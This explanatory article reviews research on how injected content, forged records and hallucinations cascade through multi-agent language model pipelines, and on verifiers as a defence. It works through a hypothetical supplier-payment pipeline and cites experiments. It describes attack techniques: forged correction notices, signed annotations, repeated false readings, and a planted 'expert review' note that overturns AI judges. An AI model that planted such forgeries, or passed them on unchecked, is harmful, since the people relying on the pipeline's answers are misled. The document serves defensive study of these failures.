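# Verification as a defence against injected content and error cascades in multi-agent language model pipelines

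## How claims travel through a pipeline, and how false ones get in

In a multi-agent language model pipeline, several language models work on one task, and the text that one produces becomes input for another. Developers build these pipelines to search large document collections, write and review code, analyse company accounts and draft reports. A false statement that enters at one step can become the system's answer, whether an attacker planted it or a model made a mistake. A common remedy is a verifier, a step that checks claims before they are used. Some verifiers give the deciding model an answer or a verdict, while others show it the source document again.

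### Agents and handoffs

An agent is a language model with a role, its own context and sometimes tools, such as a search function or access to files. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes: its instructions, the question, and any documents and messages. Two agents can run on the same model without sharing any context. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) treats each agent in its five-step chain as a separate call to a model, with a fresh context and no memory of earlier calls. Anything in one agent's context that it leaves out of its message is lost to the next agent.

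Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, delegates parts of it to sub-agents and decides on the final answer. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding assistant, Anthropic recommends using a sub-agent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or file contents. The sub-agent does that work in its own context and returns only a summary. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, it can go through dozens of files without any of their content reaching the main conversation. By default, a user-defined sub-agent runs on the same model as the main conversation, though the documentation lists cheaper models as a way to control costs.

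A handoff is the point at which one agent's output passes to the next. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for one agent delegating a task to another, as when a customer service agent passes a refund request to a refund agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes a main agent that stays responsible for the answer and calls specialists as tools. The wider sense is more useful for tracing errors, because text passes between agents in both arrangements.

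A hypothetical firm pays its suppliers using a pipeline of three agents: a reader, an analyst and a writer. The analyst is the orchestrator, and the reader is its sub-agent. For one job, the budget is $5,000, and a contract in a folder sets the fee at $4,200. The reader searches the folder and reports the fee to the analyst, which decides what the firm owes and compares it with the budget. The writer then drafts the payment memo. When the pipeline works correctly, the reader reports $4,200 and the analyst finds the job $800 under budget.

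Now someone plants a "correction notice" in the folder alongside the contract, putting the fee at $7,200. A careful reader could spot that the notice is dated earlier than the contract it supposedly corrects and lacks the reference number that every genuine document in the folder carries. If the reader reports $7,200 anyway, the analyst finds the job $2,200 over budget, and the writer produces a paragraph about the overrun.

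How much else passes between agents depends on the design. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text, with no source documents and no note of where a figure came from. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a pipeline in which every agent sees the original prompt and the outputs of all earlier agents. Cao and Dou compare plain text with a structured record of the claim and its support status, source, evidence and transmission history.

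Such a record is an example of provenance, the account of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes what the surrounding software logs from what an agent reports about itself. A log can show that the reader opened the contract. A citation in the reader's own report is weaker evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use. Neither shows that the contract supports the figure.

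### Three ways in

The $7,200 figure could also enter through an injected instruction in one of the folder's files, directing automated readers to disregard the contract and report that fee. Such attacks can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classifies them mainly by channel: the user's input (direct injection), the documents and tool results that an agent fetches (indirect injection), and the messages agents send each other (inter-agent injection). The paper assumes an attacker who controls some of the content that at least one agent processes but does not control any of the agents.

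The correction notice is a forged record that contains no commands, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. To plant it, an attacker only needs to be able to write a file where an agent will read it. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, plant similar forgeries in an archive of fictional facts. One is a notice that an earlier record has been superseded, another is an annotation signed by a senior archivist, and a third consists of several later sources that repeat the false reading. The genuine record stays in place, so the right answer can still be recovered. All but one of the record forgeries have the same two faults as the notice in the firm's folder. An explicit instruction to automated readers failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried it, while several of the forged records got through.

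False claims can also enter through honest error, without an attacker. The reader might copy the fee from another supplier's contract in the same folder, or produce $7,200 with no source at all, which is called a hallucination. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, report a live case from their own system for answering questions about company filings. They asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, and the system answered with figures for AMD, a different chip maker, under NVIDIA's name. One of its agents was still reading a bundled sample file. The system's validator, which is ordinary code, accepted the answer on the first attempt because every number matched a computed note and every cited identifier existed.

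After one handoff, these cases can become indistinguishable. The analyst receives a line putting the fee at $7,200 but does not see the command, the early date, the missing reference number or the other supplier's name. A careful reader could add that the notice has no reference number, and in Wang and Mannby's runs some sub-agents kept a warning of that kind in their reports while others dropped it. Without the warning, the analyst has no trace of an attack to detect, so a defence at that point has to test the claim itself.

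Telling the analyst to stick to its evidence does not help, because that evidence includes messages from upstream agents. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error contradicts the reference for the task, here the contract. A faithfulness error is a claim that the evidence available to the agent contradicts or fails to support. A reader that invents $7,200 from a clean folder commits both. The analyst that repeats the figure commits only the factuality error, because the reader's message supports it.

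### What the deciding agent sees

If the analyst opens the folder itself, it has both the contract and the notice in its context and can compare their dates. This case is direct manipulation, in which false content or a false argument reaches the deciding agent without an intermediary. The content could also be a message from another agent arguing at length that the parties amended the fee.

When the reader sits between the analyst and the files, the analyst sees only the reader's report. Wang and Mannby's main experiment compares direct reading with this kind of delegation. In one condition, the orchestrator searches the files with its own tools. In the other, at least in Claude Code, it has only the delegation tool, so its only evidence is the sub-agent's output. Orchestrators that recognised a forgery when they read it themselves often accepted it from a weaker sub-agent's report, so testing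 the analyst alone can give a misleading picture of the firm's pipeline.

An error cascade begins when later steps repeat the false claim or build on it, whether or not an attacker is involved. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output entails the falsehood, or if its conclusion would fail without it. A search for the wrong number can miss the second case, because a memo about a $2,200 overrun may depend entirely on the false $7,200 figure without mentioning it.

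### Four questions about a verifier

A summary labelled "verified" has not necessarily been checked. In Cao and Dou's experiment, every agent's task is to write a concise "verified" summary, but nobody supplies new evidence or independently checks whether the summary is true. Four questions give a better idea of what a verifier can do.

The errors a verifier can catch depend on what it can read. Singh and Pawar's reviewer has no source documents, so it can test only internal consistency. The firm's figures would pass that test because a fee of $7,200 and an overrun of $2,200 agree with each other. A verifier that reads the same evidence as the agent it checks can catch a miscopied figure but not an error in the evidence itself. Rajpurohit and colleagues therefore separate a check against the shared evidence from a check against the original passage.

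What does it pass on? It could be a bare rejection, a corrected figure, or the fee clause from the contract.

A gate is a verifier that runs at a handoff, where it can stop or correct a claim before the next agent reads it. Other verifiers run only on the finished output.

A check helps only if someone can act on its finding. In one of Singh and Pawar's conditions, the check runs after the last agent, so no agent remains to receive a correction. A person who reads the flag before the payment is sent could still stop it. Gates do better in principle, but they depend on the next agent using the correction, and in Singh and Pawar's runs that agent sometimes didn't.

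| Question | Answer-only verifier | Evidence-supplying verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Anything from the draft alone to the contract | The source it quotes, ideally the contract |
| What does it pass on? | "Reject", or "the fee is $4,200" | The fee clause itself, with or without a comment |
| When does it run? | At any handoff, or at the end | Before the analyst decides |
| Who can act on it? | Any later agent or person prepared to take its word | The analyst, by comparing the clause with the reader's report |

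The defining difference is what the verifier passes on. An answer-only verifier may have read the contract carefully, and it may have the power to block. The FinVeriQA validator returns only a pass or a fail, but a fail makes the system rewrite the answer once and then fall back on a template. The validator missed the AMD figures because of what it could read and what it compared.

An answer-only verifier gives the analyst in the example just a second assertion. The analyst then has $7,200 from the reader, $4,200 from the verifier, and no document to help it choose between them. A verifier that supplies evidence can also mislead the analyst, because if it retrieves the planted notice instead of the contract, it will quote the forgery.

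### What the studies count

Researchers score these failures in several ways:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacks that a judge, whether a person or a program, counts as successful. For Paul and Nandy, success means that an agent acted outside its permitted scope, which covers much more than a wrong fee.
- *Harmful revision* is Wang and Mannby's measure. The agent answers correctly when the attack is absent and gives the attacker's wrong answer once the forgery reaches it. An analyst that gets the fee wrong even with a clean folder does not count.
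- *Survival* is the share of introduced errors still present in the final output. Singh and Pawar insert 346 wrong figures just after the first agent and follow them to the end. Confusingly, they also use the word for errors that a detector misses, and an error can sit in the text with a flag on it.
- *Silent error* means a wrong answer that no check has flagged. Ordinary mistakes count too. The model that Rajpurohit and colleagues tested answered only half the questions correctly before they corrupted any evidence.
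- *Wrongful rejection* occurs when a check stops or changes a true claim, such as the correct $4,200. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) found that generic verification lowered accuracy, while a more selective method gained by leaving correct calculations alone.

The same event can score differently on each measure. If the analyst adopts $7,200 from the notice and a final check flags the memo, that counts as a harmful revision and a surviving error, but not as a silent error.

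Comparing rates between studies is harder still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition. They focus on jailbreaking, the attempt to make a model comply with harmful requests, but expect the argument to hold for other adversarial testing.

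Paul and Nandy rewrite attacks that fail in early rounds, run each kind of attack on three models, and report the highest success rate. Wang and Mannby fix the faults in their forgeries in advance and never tune them to a model. A lower success rate from Wang and Mannby would therefore not show that their system is safer.

Figures for wrongful rejection have the same problem. Singh and Pawar found one mistake among 266 gate interventions, which measures how often interventions were wrong but not how many true figures the gate stopped. Paul and Nandy report a 2.3% false positive rate for a classifier that screens messages for instructions. *FormaFin* (2026), a system that checks financial answers against generated formulas, has a false-flag rate of about 5%, or at most 0.8% on the contract clauses where two formula generators agree.

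Comparisons are safer between conditions of a single experiment that differ only in the verifier. Even then, small differences are suspect, because when Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs.

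## How delegation and repeated handoffs spread an error

Wang and Mannby's main experiment used the same 180 questions and the same forgeries for direct reading and delegation, so the gap between the two conditions is an estimate of how much harm delegation does.

### Reading the files or relying on a report

Each question is about an invented fact, such as which of two people designed the fictional Velra compact, so a model cannot answer from general knowledge. Both names appear in the genuine record, so it also cannot answer by picking the only name it finds. The basic store holds 12 genuine files and one forged file.

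The experiment used three harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and run its sub-agents. Two are commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and in Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to GPT-5.6-terra. The third, the reference harness, is a 200-line program that Wang and Mannby wrote. Its orchestrators were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and its weaker sub-agents were gpt-oss-20b, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

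Codex has no setting to disable the orchestrator's file tools, so with Codex, Wang and Mannby told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each run.

The table counts harmful revisions. The "combined" forgery puts a correction notice, a signed annotation and repeated false readings into one store of 35 files.

| Harness | Forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Delegates to a weaker model | Delegates to the same model |
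|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Combined | 1/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Signed annotation | 1/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex | Signed annotation | 0/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Reference | Repeated false reading | 0/540 | 553/900 | 11/540 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31/180 | 128/180 | not run |
| Codex | Combined | 99/180 | 122/180 | not run |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172/180 | 180/180 | not run |

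In the first four rows, the orchestrators made two harmful revisions in 1,080 direct readings. With a weaker sub-agent in between, the rate rose to 11–61%. The 61% figure pools five pairings in the reference harness, which ranged from 92 of 180 for GPT-5.5 with GPT-5-nano to 148 of 180 for Opus 4.6 with gpt-oss-20b. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini are years old, so the two commercial products are a better guide to current practice.

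The effect occurs in more than one archive. On small samples from an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators that read the combined forgery directly made no harmful revisions in 59 trials, while delegated systems made 32 in 60.

The last three rows show that even a strong model sometimes accepts a forgery it reads itself. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 facts without delegating and on all 180 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby also tested a notice without two signs of forgery, the early date and the missing reference number. Both products then failed on at least 173 of 180 facts, whether or not they delegated. So delegation does harm when the sub-agent misses a forgery that the orchestrator would have caught. If the payment firm's analyst would accept the planted notice anyway, a better reader may not prevent the error.

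Susceptibility also differed between harnesses in ways that are hard to predict. Repeated false readings did much harm in the reference harness but never misled Codex, with or without delegation. No explicit instruction worked, so these results concern forged records and provide little evidence about injected commands.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their results for the signed annotation fit this conclusion well. Haiku 4.5 alone failed on 22 facts, compared with 20 for the delegated system, and GPT-5.6-terra alone failed on 58, compared with 44. But for the combined forgery, Haiku alone failed on 136 facts and the delegated system failed on 75. Either Opus 5 rejected many of Haiku's errors, or Haiku did better when asked for a report than when asked to choose an answer.

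The sub-agent alone and the full system also often failed on different facts. Of the 20 facts on which Claude Code failed with the signed annotation, Haiku had failed on only five when tested alone, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. The overlap was significantly greater than chance only in Codex. A developer who tests the sub-agent alone may learn roughly how often the system will fail, but not on which facts.

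### What the controls rule out

Delegation changes several things at once, and Wang and Mannby used three controls to separate them.

They first repeated the delegation with no forgery in the store. If ordinary summarising lost enough information to produce wrong answers, errors would have appeared here too. Neither product made any errors on the 180 facts.

They then gave the orchestrator a sub-agent running on the same model. Harm almost disappeared (last column of the table), although GPT-5.5 delegating to itself still failed on six of 180 facts. The handoff alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, and the sub-agent's weakness also matters.

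The third control concerns the sub-agent's brief. The orchestrator writes this brief itself, and it tends to be a question about what the files contain, whereas the direct reader's prompt requires a choice between two names. Wang and Mannby gave the sub-agent the direct reader's prompt word for word. If the wording caused the failures, they should then disappear. This test was possible only in the reference harness, because outsiders cannot rewrite the brief in either commercial product. The paper gives no separate figure for the result.

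The same-model runs provide some of the missing evidence. Their sub-agents also worked from an improvised brief but rarely passed on a forgery. A vague brief therefore cannot be the whole cause, though it might still impair a weak model more than a strong one.

Delegation may also spread errors because orchestrators trust text more when it arrives as the result of a task they assigned. Wang and Mannby gave models the same forged report, either as a sub-agent's result or as a message from a peer. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came from a sub-agent and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from a peer, though the second sample is small.

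### What the report leaves out

Claude Code exposes the sub-agent's messages, so Wang and Mannby could compare Opus 5's own reading of the files with the reports it received from Haiku 4.5. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery directly, it flagged the missing provenance in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once. Haiku's reports included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs.

The warning seems to have helped. Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included the warning (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it was missing (64%). But 22% is still far above the rate for direct readings, where Opus 5 failed once in 180 runs. In those 21 runs, Opus 5 received the warning and did not act on it, so the sub-agent is not the only component at fault.

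These figures show only an association, because nobody assigned the warnings at random and the facts on which Haiku noticed a problem may have been easier for other reasons. The results for the signed annotation are another reason for caution. Haiku dropped the warning even more often there, keeping it in 55 of 180 reports, yet harm followed in 4 of those 55 (7%) and 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

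Wang and Mannby offer "suppressed verification" as a possible explanation. An orchestrator that searches the files itself keeps finding material to compare, such as the date of the genuine record, while one that receives a finished report has less reason to look further. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack also failed to transfer to a code repository, where a single search is enough to check a claim.

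Wang and Mannby present this as a hypothesis. The turn counts cannot confirm or refute it, because delegation changes the information the orchestrator receives as well as how long it runs. In Claude Code, the delegating orchestrator had also lost its file tools, which partly explains why it took fewer turns. A proper test, which they have not run, would keep the delegation and vary only whether the orchestrator checks the original record.

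*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents, which cite their sources when they report back. Even when nobody has forged a report, the main agent needs these citations to distinguish a well-supported conclusion from a hallucination or a misreading, because it never sees the work behind the report.

An orchestrator can also leave out details when it delegates, so that a sub-agent works carefully on the wrong task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, the orchestrator had a required detail but did not pass it on in 29 of 292 builds. One example is the exact name of a data field, which a coding sub-agent cannot work out from a paraphrase. Most of these omissions occurred on compliance reviews, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

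### Longer chains

Each additional handoff moves the deciding agent further from the files. In a simulated chain from Wang and Mannby's work on defences, agents that saw only a deceived worker's report repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases.

Small losses also add up. If each handoff independently keeps a given detail 95% of the time, the detail survives five handoffs about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Real losses are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why accurate copying matters. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that in relays of several agents, how accurately each agent copies matters more than how well it writes.

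Summarising a summary may lose more information than writing the first one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on knowledge that the agents first had to work out from evidence. Every model lost some of it in handoffs, and most of the loss came from summarising an earlier summary. A system that keeps a running summary of its work does this repeatedly.

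Readers may not notice the decline. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people compared original texts with versions that had passed through 100 rounds of AI rewriting. They found the rewritten versions more polished and credible, even though these conveyed less accurate factual information. Few pipelines have 100 steps, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the finding is a reason not to judge a final report by how well it reads. Singh and Pawar argue that repeated rewriting can also remove the details a later checker would need.

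*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it. In one collection of failures from two multi-agent systems, fabricated facts showed symptoms after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. In one of the two systems, Magentic-One, about 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent had used.

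Later agents often don't repair such errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Running every agent on the same model can make this worse, because the agents are likely to miss the same errors.

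### When some agents are honestly misinformed

An error can spread through a group of agents even when none of them is malicious. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate a question after giving some of them a false passage. A language model had written the passages to mislead, but the agents that received them followed the same rules as the others and were not instructed to deceive. The questions covered commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and factual knowledge. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

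To find out what causes the damage, Becker and colleagues compared accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, across a series of conditions:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From one uninformed agent to a majority vote of three independent answers | At most 0.04 either way |
| From that vote to a debate among three uninformed agents | At most 0.04 either way |
| From that debate to one in which all three have read the false passage | A loss of 0.14 to 0.47 |

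An "uninformed" agent answered without an added passage. Discussion made almost no difference when no agent had read anything false, and misinformation accounted for nearly all of the loss. A fully misinformed debate ended 0.16 to 0.45 below a single uninformed agent.

Becker and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote among three independent answers, one of them from a model that had read the false passage. Debate was never significantly better than this vote, so its apparent robustness to one misinformed agent in three came from the other two outnumbering it. On moral questions, debate was worse than the vote for all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.12 when the debaters also decided by vote. Discussion with the misinformed agent weakened the protection that the majority provided.

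Discussion helped when most of the agents had read the falsehood, raising accuracy by up to 0.24 over the matched vote, though Llama-3.3 gained much less consistently than the other two models. The near-zero effect of interaction therefore applies to groups without misinformation.

The misinformed agent disagreed with 50–93% of its peers' answers, against 7–39% for uninformed agents, so it had more chances to change another agent's answer. But an uninformed agent was no more likely to switch after disagreeing with the misinformed agent than after disagreeing with another uninformed agent. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

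These debates used only passages that two other models had judged to be effectively misleading. On the moral and commonsense questions, such passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the other passages. The losses in the table therefore show how much damage a convincing, relevant falsehood can do, and a typical mistake would probably do less.

Becker and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. A one-sentence warning to the agents that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 0.18 in accuracy under voting, and did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. The second remedy was a separate verifier that listed unsupported claims after the agents had stated their solutions but before they voted. It changed 2–25% of final answers but never improved accuracy.

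### Damaged files and hidden failures

In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, whereas in most pipelines they do different jobs. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a team with specialist agents for tables, documents, images and audio. A coordinator chose which agent would work next, and the agents shared their results in a common workspace.

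Mazhar and colleagues used 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often come with attached files. For each comparison, they ran a task once normally and once after damaging what the system had extracted from a file, by swapping table columns, changing numbers, blurring images or adding noise to recordings. This produced 614 pairs of runs with GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

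Each run was recorded as a sequence of events, such as the choice of agent and the use of a tool, ignoring differences in wording. The distance between two runs is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A distance of 0 means that the two sequences are identical. Repeated clean runs had a median distance of 0, so ordinary variation explains little of the results below.

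| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same or nearly the same path | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different path | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In 15.3% of pairs, the damage changed the outcome while the system worked almost as before. With one watermarked image, for instance, the same agents used the same tools in the same order but left several fractions out of the answer. These runs used about as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as the clean runs. An alarm for unusual behaviour or rising token use would therefore have missed them.

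The 40.3% show the opposite pattern. After symbols appeared among the numbers in a spreadsheet, one run grew from three steps to nine, with repeated calculations and fact-checking, and reached the same result as the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but the clean run's result could itself have been wrong. Extra work did not guarantee a correct answer either. Of the runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens, 16.3% were correct.

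The team could include a fact checker that compares claims with evidence from the attachments, but the checker would miss these errors if it read the same damaged extract.

Mazhar and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend on their system. The choice of model alone made a difference. Detours followed by recovery occurred in 48.6% of GPT-5-mini's runs and 35.4% of Llama's.

A correct final answer doesn't show whether an agent rejected an error outright or adopted it before a later agent corrected it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, also compared normal and disturbed runs, but measured the change in each agent's input and output separately. They estimated how strongly a change in each agent's input alters its output, then combined these estimates along the connections between agents to predict the effect on the final output.

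Across six kinds of workflow on three Qwen models, the predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A regression that skipped the individual agents reached 0.47. The method predicts how much the content changes, not the probability of a wrong answer. Still, the result suggests that the damage depends on how weak an agent is, which agents read its output, and where the error enters.

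### When later agents remove errors

*Hallucination Cascade* is the main counterexample to the idea that errors grow with every handoff. In its three-agent chains, the average hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgement of each claim.

Some of this fall may come from the order of the models. The averages in the paper imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then Llama-3-70B, so the effect of position can't be separated from each model's habits. In a further test that varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Both of the GPT-5.3 scores are well below the 0.417 it averaged when it went first, which suggests that the order doesn't explain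 all of the improvement.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The paper's tracking of individual claims helps explain how accuracy and the hallucination score could both drop. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Another 15.2% were deleted or "overcorrected", a category for true claims that a later agent distorted or needlessly removed, and an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less.

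The topics also matter, because the chains wrote about subjects such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire, where a later model can use its own training to correct an earlier one. That training does not help a model correct an error about Wang and Mannby's invented facts or the fee in the payment firm's contract.

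## Verifiers that only state an answer or a verdict

In the payment firm, an answer-only verifier reads the reader's report of $7,200, sometimes with other material, and sends the analyst a short result. If the result is only "wrong", the analyst has no figure to use and has to stop, ask again or guess. If the verifier sends a replacement, such as "the fee is $4,200", the analyst still has to weigh it against the reader's figure.

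### What a verdict can add

If the verifier sees only the reader's report, its conclusions about the contract must come from that report or from its own general knowledge. The data processing inequality in information theory is a precise version of this limit, and it uses a quantity called mutual information.

The mutual information between two things, written I(X;Y), measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated. If the fee is equally likely to be $4,200 or $7,200, the uncertainty is one bit. An answer from a reader that is always right removes the whole bit, while an answer from one that is right 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits on average.

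Let S be the source, R the report and V the verdict. If S can affect V only through R, then

I(S;V) ≤ I(S;R).

The verdict cannot contain more information about the contract than the report does. It also adds nothing about the contract for anyone who already has the report, as the analyst does.

The same inequality applies to any message between agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) prove that the lowest error rate achievable from a message is never below the lowest achievable from the full context behind it. Their proof is that an agent with the full context could write the same message itself and then follow the recipient's decision rule.

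The limit doesn't apply to a verifier that has its own knowledge or its own access to the source. But general knowledge doesn't include the firm's fee, and relying on it can do harm. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge confined to the supplied text must rely on its prior beliefs when the text lacks a necessary fact, and it may penalise valid work that it doesn't recognise. For example, the firm's verifier might reject the correct fee of $4,200 because similar jobs usually cost more.

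*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests the detection of invented legal citations, concludes that poor access to information limits verification, no matter how capable the model is. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the official federal system charges by the page. The large free databases are incomplete and do not record whether a precedent is still good law.

The inequality limits only information, so a verifier can still help by doing more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that messages add no information when every agent already has the same evidence, but notes that the proof assumes an ideal reader. A real model can improve its answer by working longer on the same text. For example, if the analyst writes that $7,200 exceeds a $5,000 budget by $2,000, a verifier can correct the subtraction without seeing the contract.

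A verifier that sees only a report cannot detect a false fee, because a genuine contract and a forged notice can produce the same report. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) states the general rule that a verifier must give two different records the same score if they reach it as identical input.

In most cases the inputs are similar without being identical. For checks that rely only on what an agent itself can see, *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) derives the bound

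α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

Here α is the probability of rejecting a good candidate and β the probability of accepting a bad one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between an observable event's probability in good cases and its probability in bad cases. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates sum to at least 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more. Making the verifier stricter only lowers β while raising α.

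### Weighing a verdict against a report

If the verifier instead has access to the contract, its correction to $4,200 is evidence about the fee, but the analyst still has to decide whether to accept it. The numbers below are illustrative. We assume that the two fees are equally likely at the start and that the reader and the verifier make mistakes independently. A trust of 0.9 means that the analyst expects an agent to be right nine times in ten.

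The analyst trusts the reader at 0.9, so the reader's report of $7,200 leaves odds of 1 to 9 that the fee is $4,200. The verifier, which the analyst trusts at 0.8, reports $4,200. That report is four times as likely if the fee is $4,200 as if it is not (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds rise to 4 × 1/9 ≈ 0.44, a probability of 0.31. The analyst therefore rejects the verifier's correction, even though it is true.

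| Trust in the verifier | Odds multiplied by | Odds for $4,200 | Probability of $4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11.00 | 0.92 |

The analyst accepts the verifier's correction only if it trusts the verifier more than it trusts the reader. The verifier's actual reliability doesn't affect this choice. If the verifier is right 99% of the time but the analyst trusts it at 0.8 and trusts the reader more, the analyst will still keep the wrong fee.

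*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for verifiers that accept or reject an answer. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the verifier's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its acceptance guarantees that the answer is correct, while acceptance by a verifier with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

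A verifier's "correct" and "wrong" verdicts can therefore deserve very different weights. If it accepts 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.1, while its rejection divides them by ten.

In *Hearsay* (2026), models judged whether records of agents' work were faithful, and some of their verdicts were of little use. One model flagged all 14 records containing a fabricated sentence, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. Another flagged 11 of the fabricated records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so on this small sample its flags did not distinguish between them. The wording of the task also mattered, because when the first model was asked only what had happened, it repeated the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

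More verifiers help if their errors are independent. Two such verifiers, each trusted at 0.8, would raise the odds that $4,200 is correct to 16/9, a probability of 0.64.

If both agents read the same forged page, their reports are not independent. Consider a verifier that opens the folder, finds the planted notice and confirms $7,200. An analyst that treats the two reports as independent multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by 4 and gets 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. But if the verifier simply copies the page that the reader copied, its report adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.90. Even 0.90 may be far too high, because when both agents copy accurately, $7,200 is only as likely to be right as the notice is to be genuine. Aksu shows that shared causes of error can leave a group of voters with an error rate that adding more voters will not remove.

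### How models respond to verdicts

Language models may not do this calculation, even when they have the numbers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios that involved imperfect partners and specified the partners' behaviour and all costs. Each scenario required three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner's work or pay for a test. Average accuracy ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

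Many of the mistakes were unnecessary tests. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they had been free. Giving the models exact probabilities corrected some errors and introduced new ones. An analyst in a real pipeline has a harder job because nobody tells it how reliable its partners are.

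Models can also give too much weight to a confident verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether another agent has completed a task. The judges could use tools to inspect the files or run the code themselves. Before some judgements, the researchers inserted a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it.

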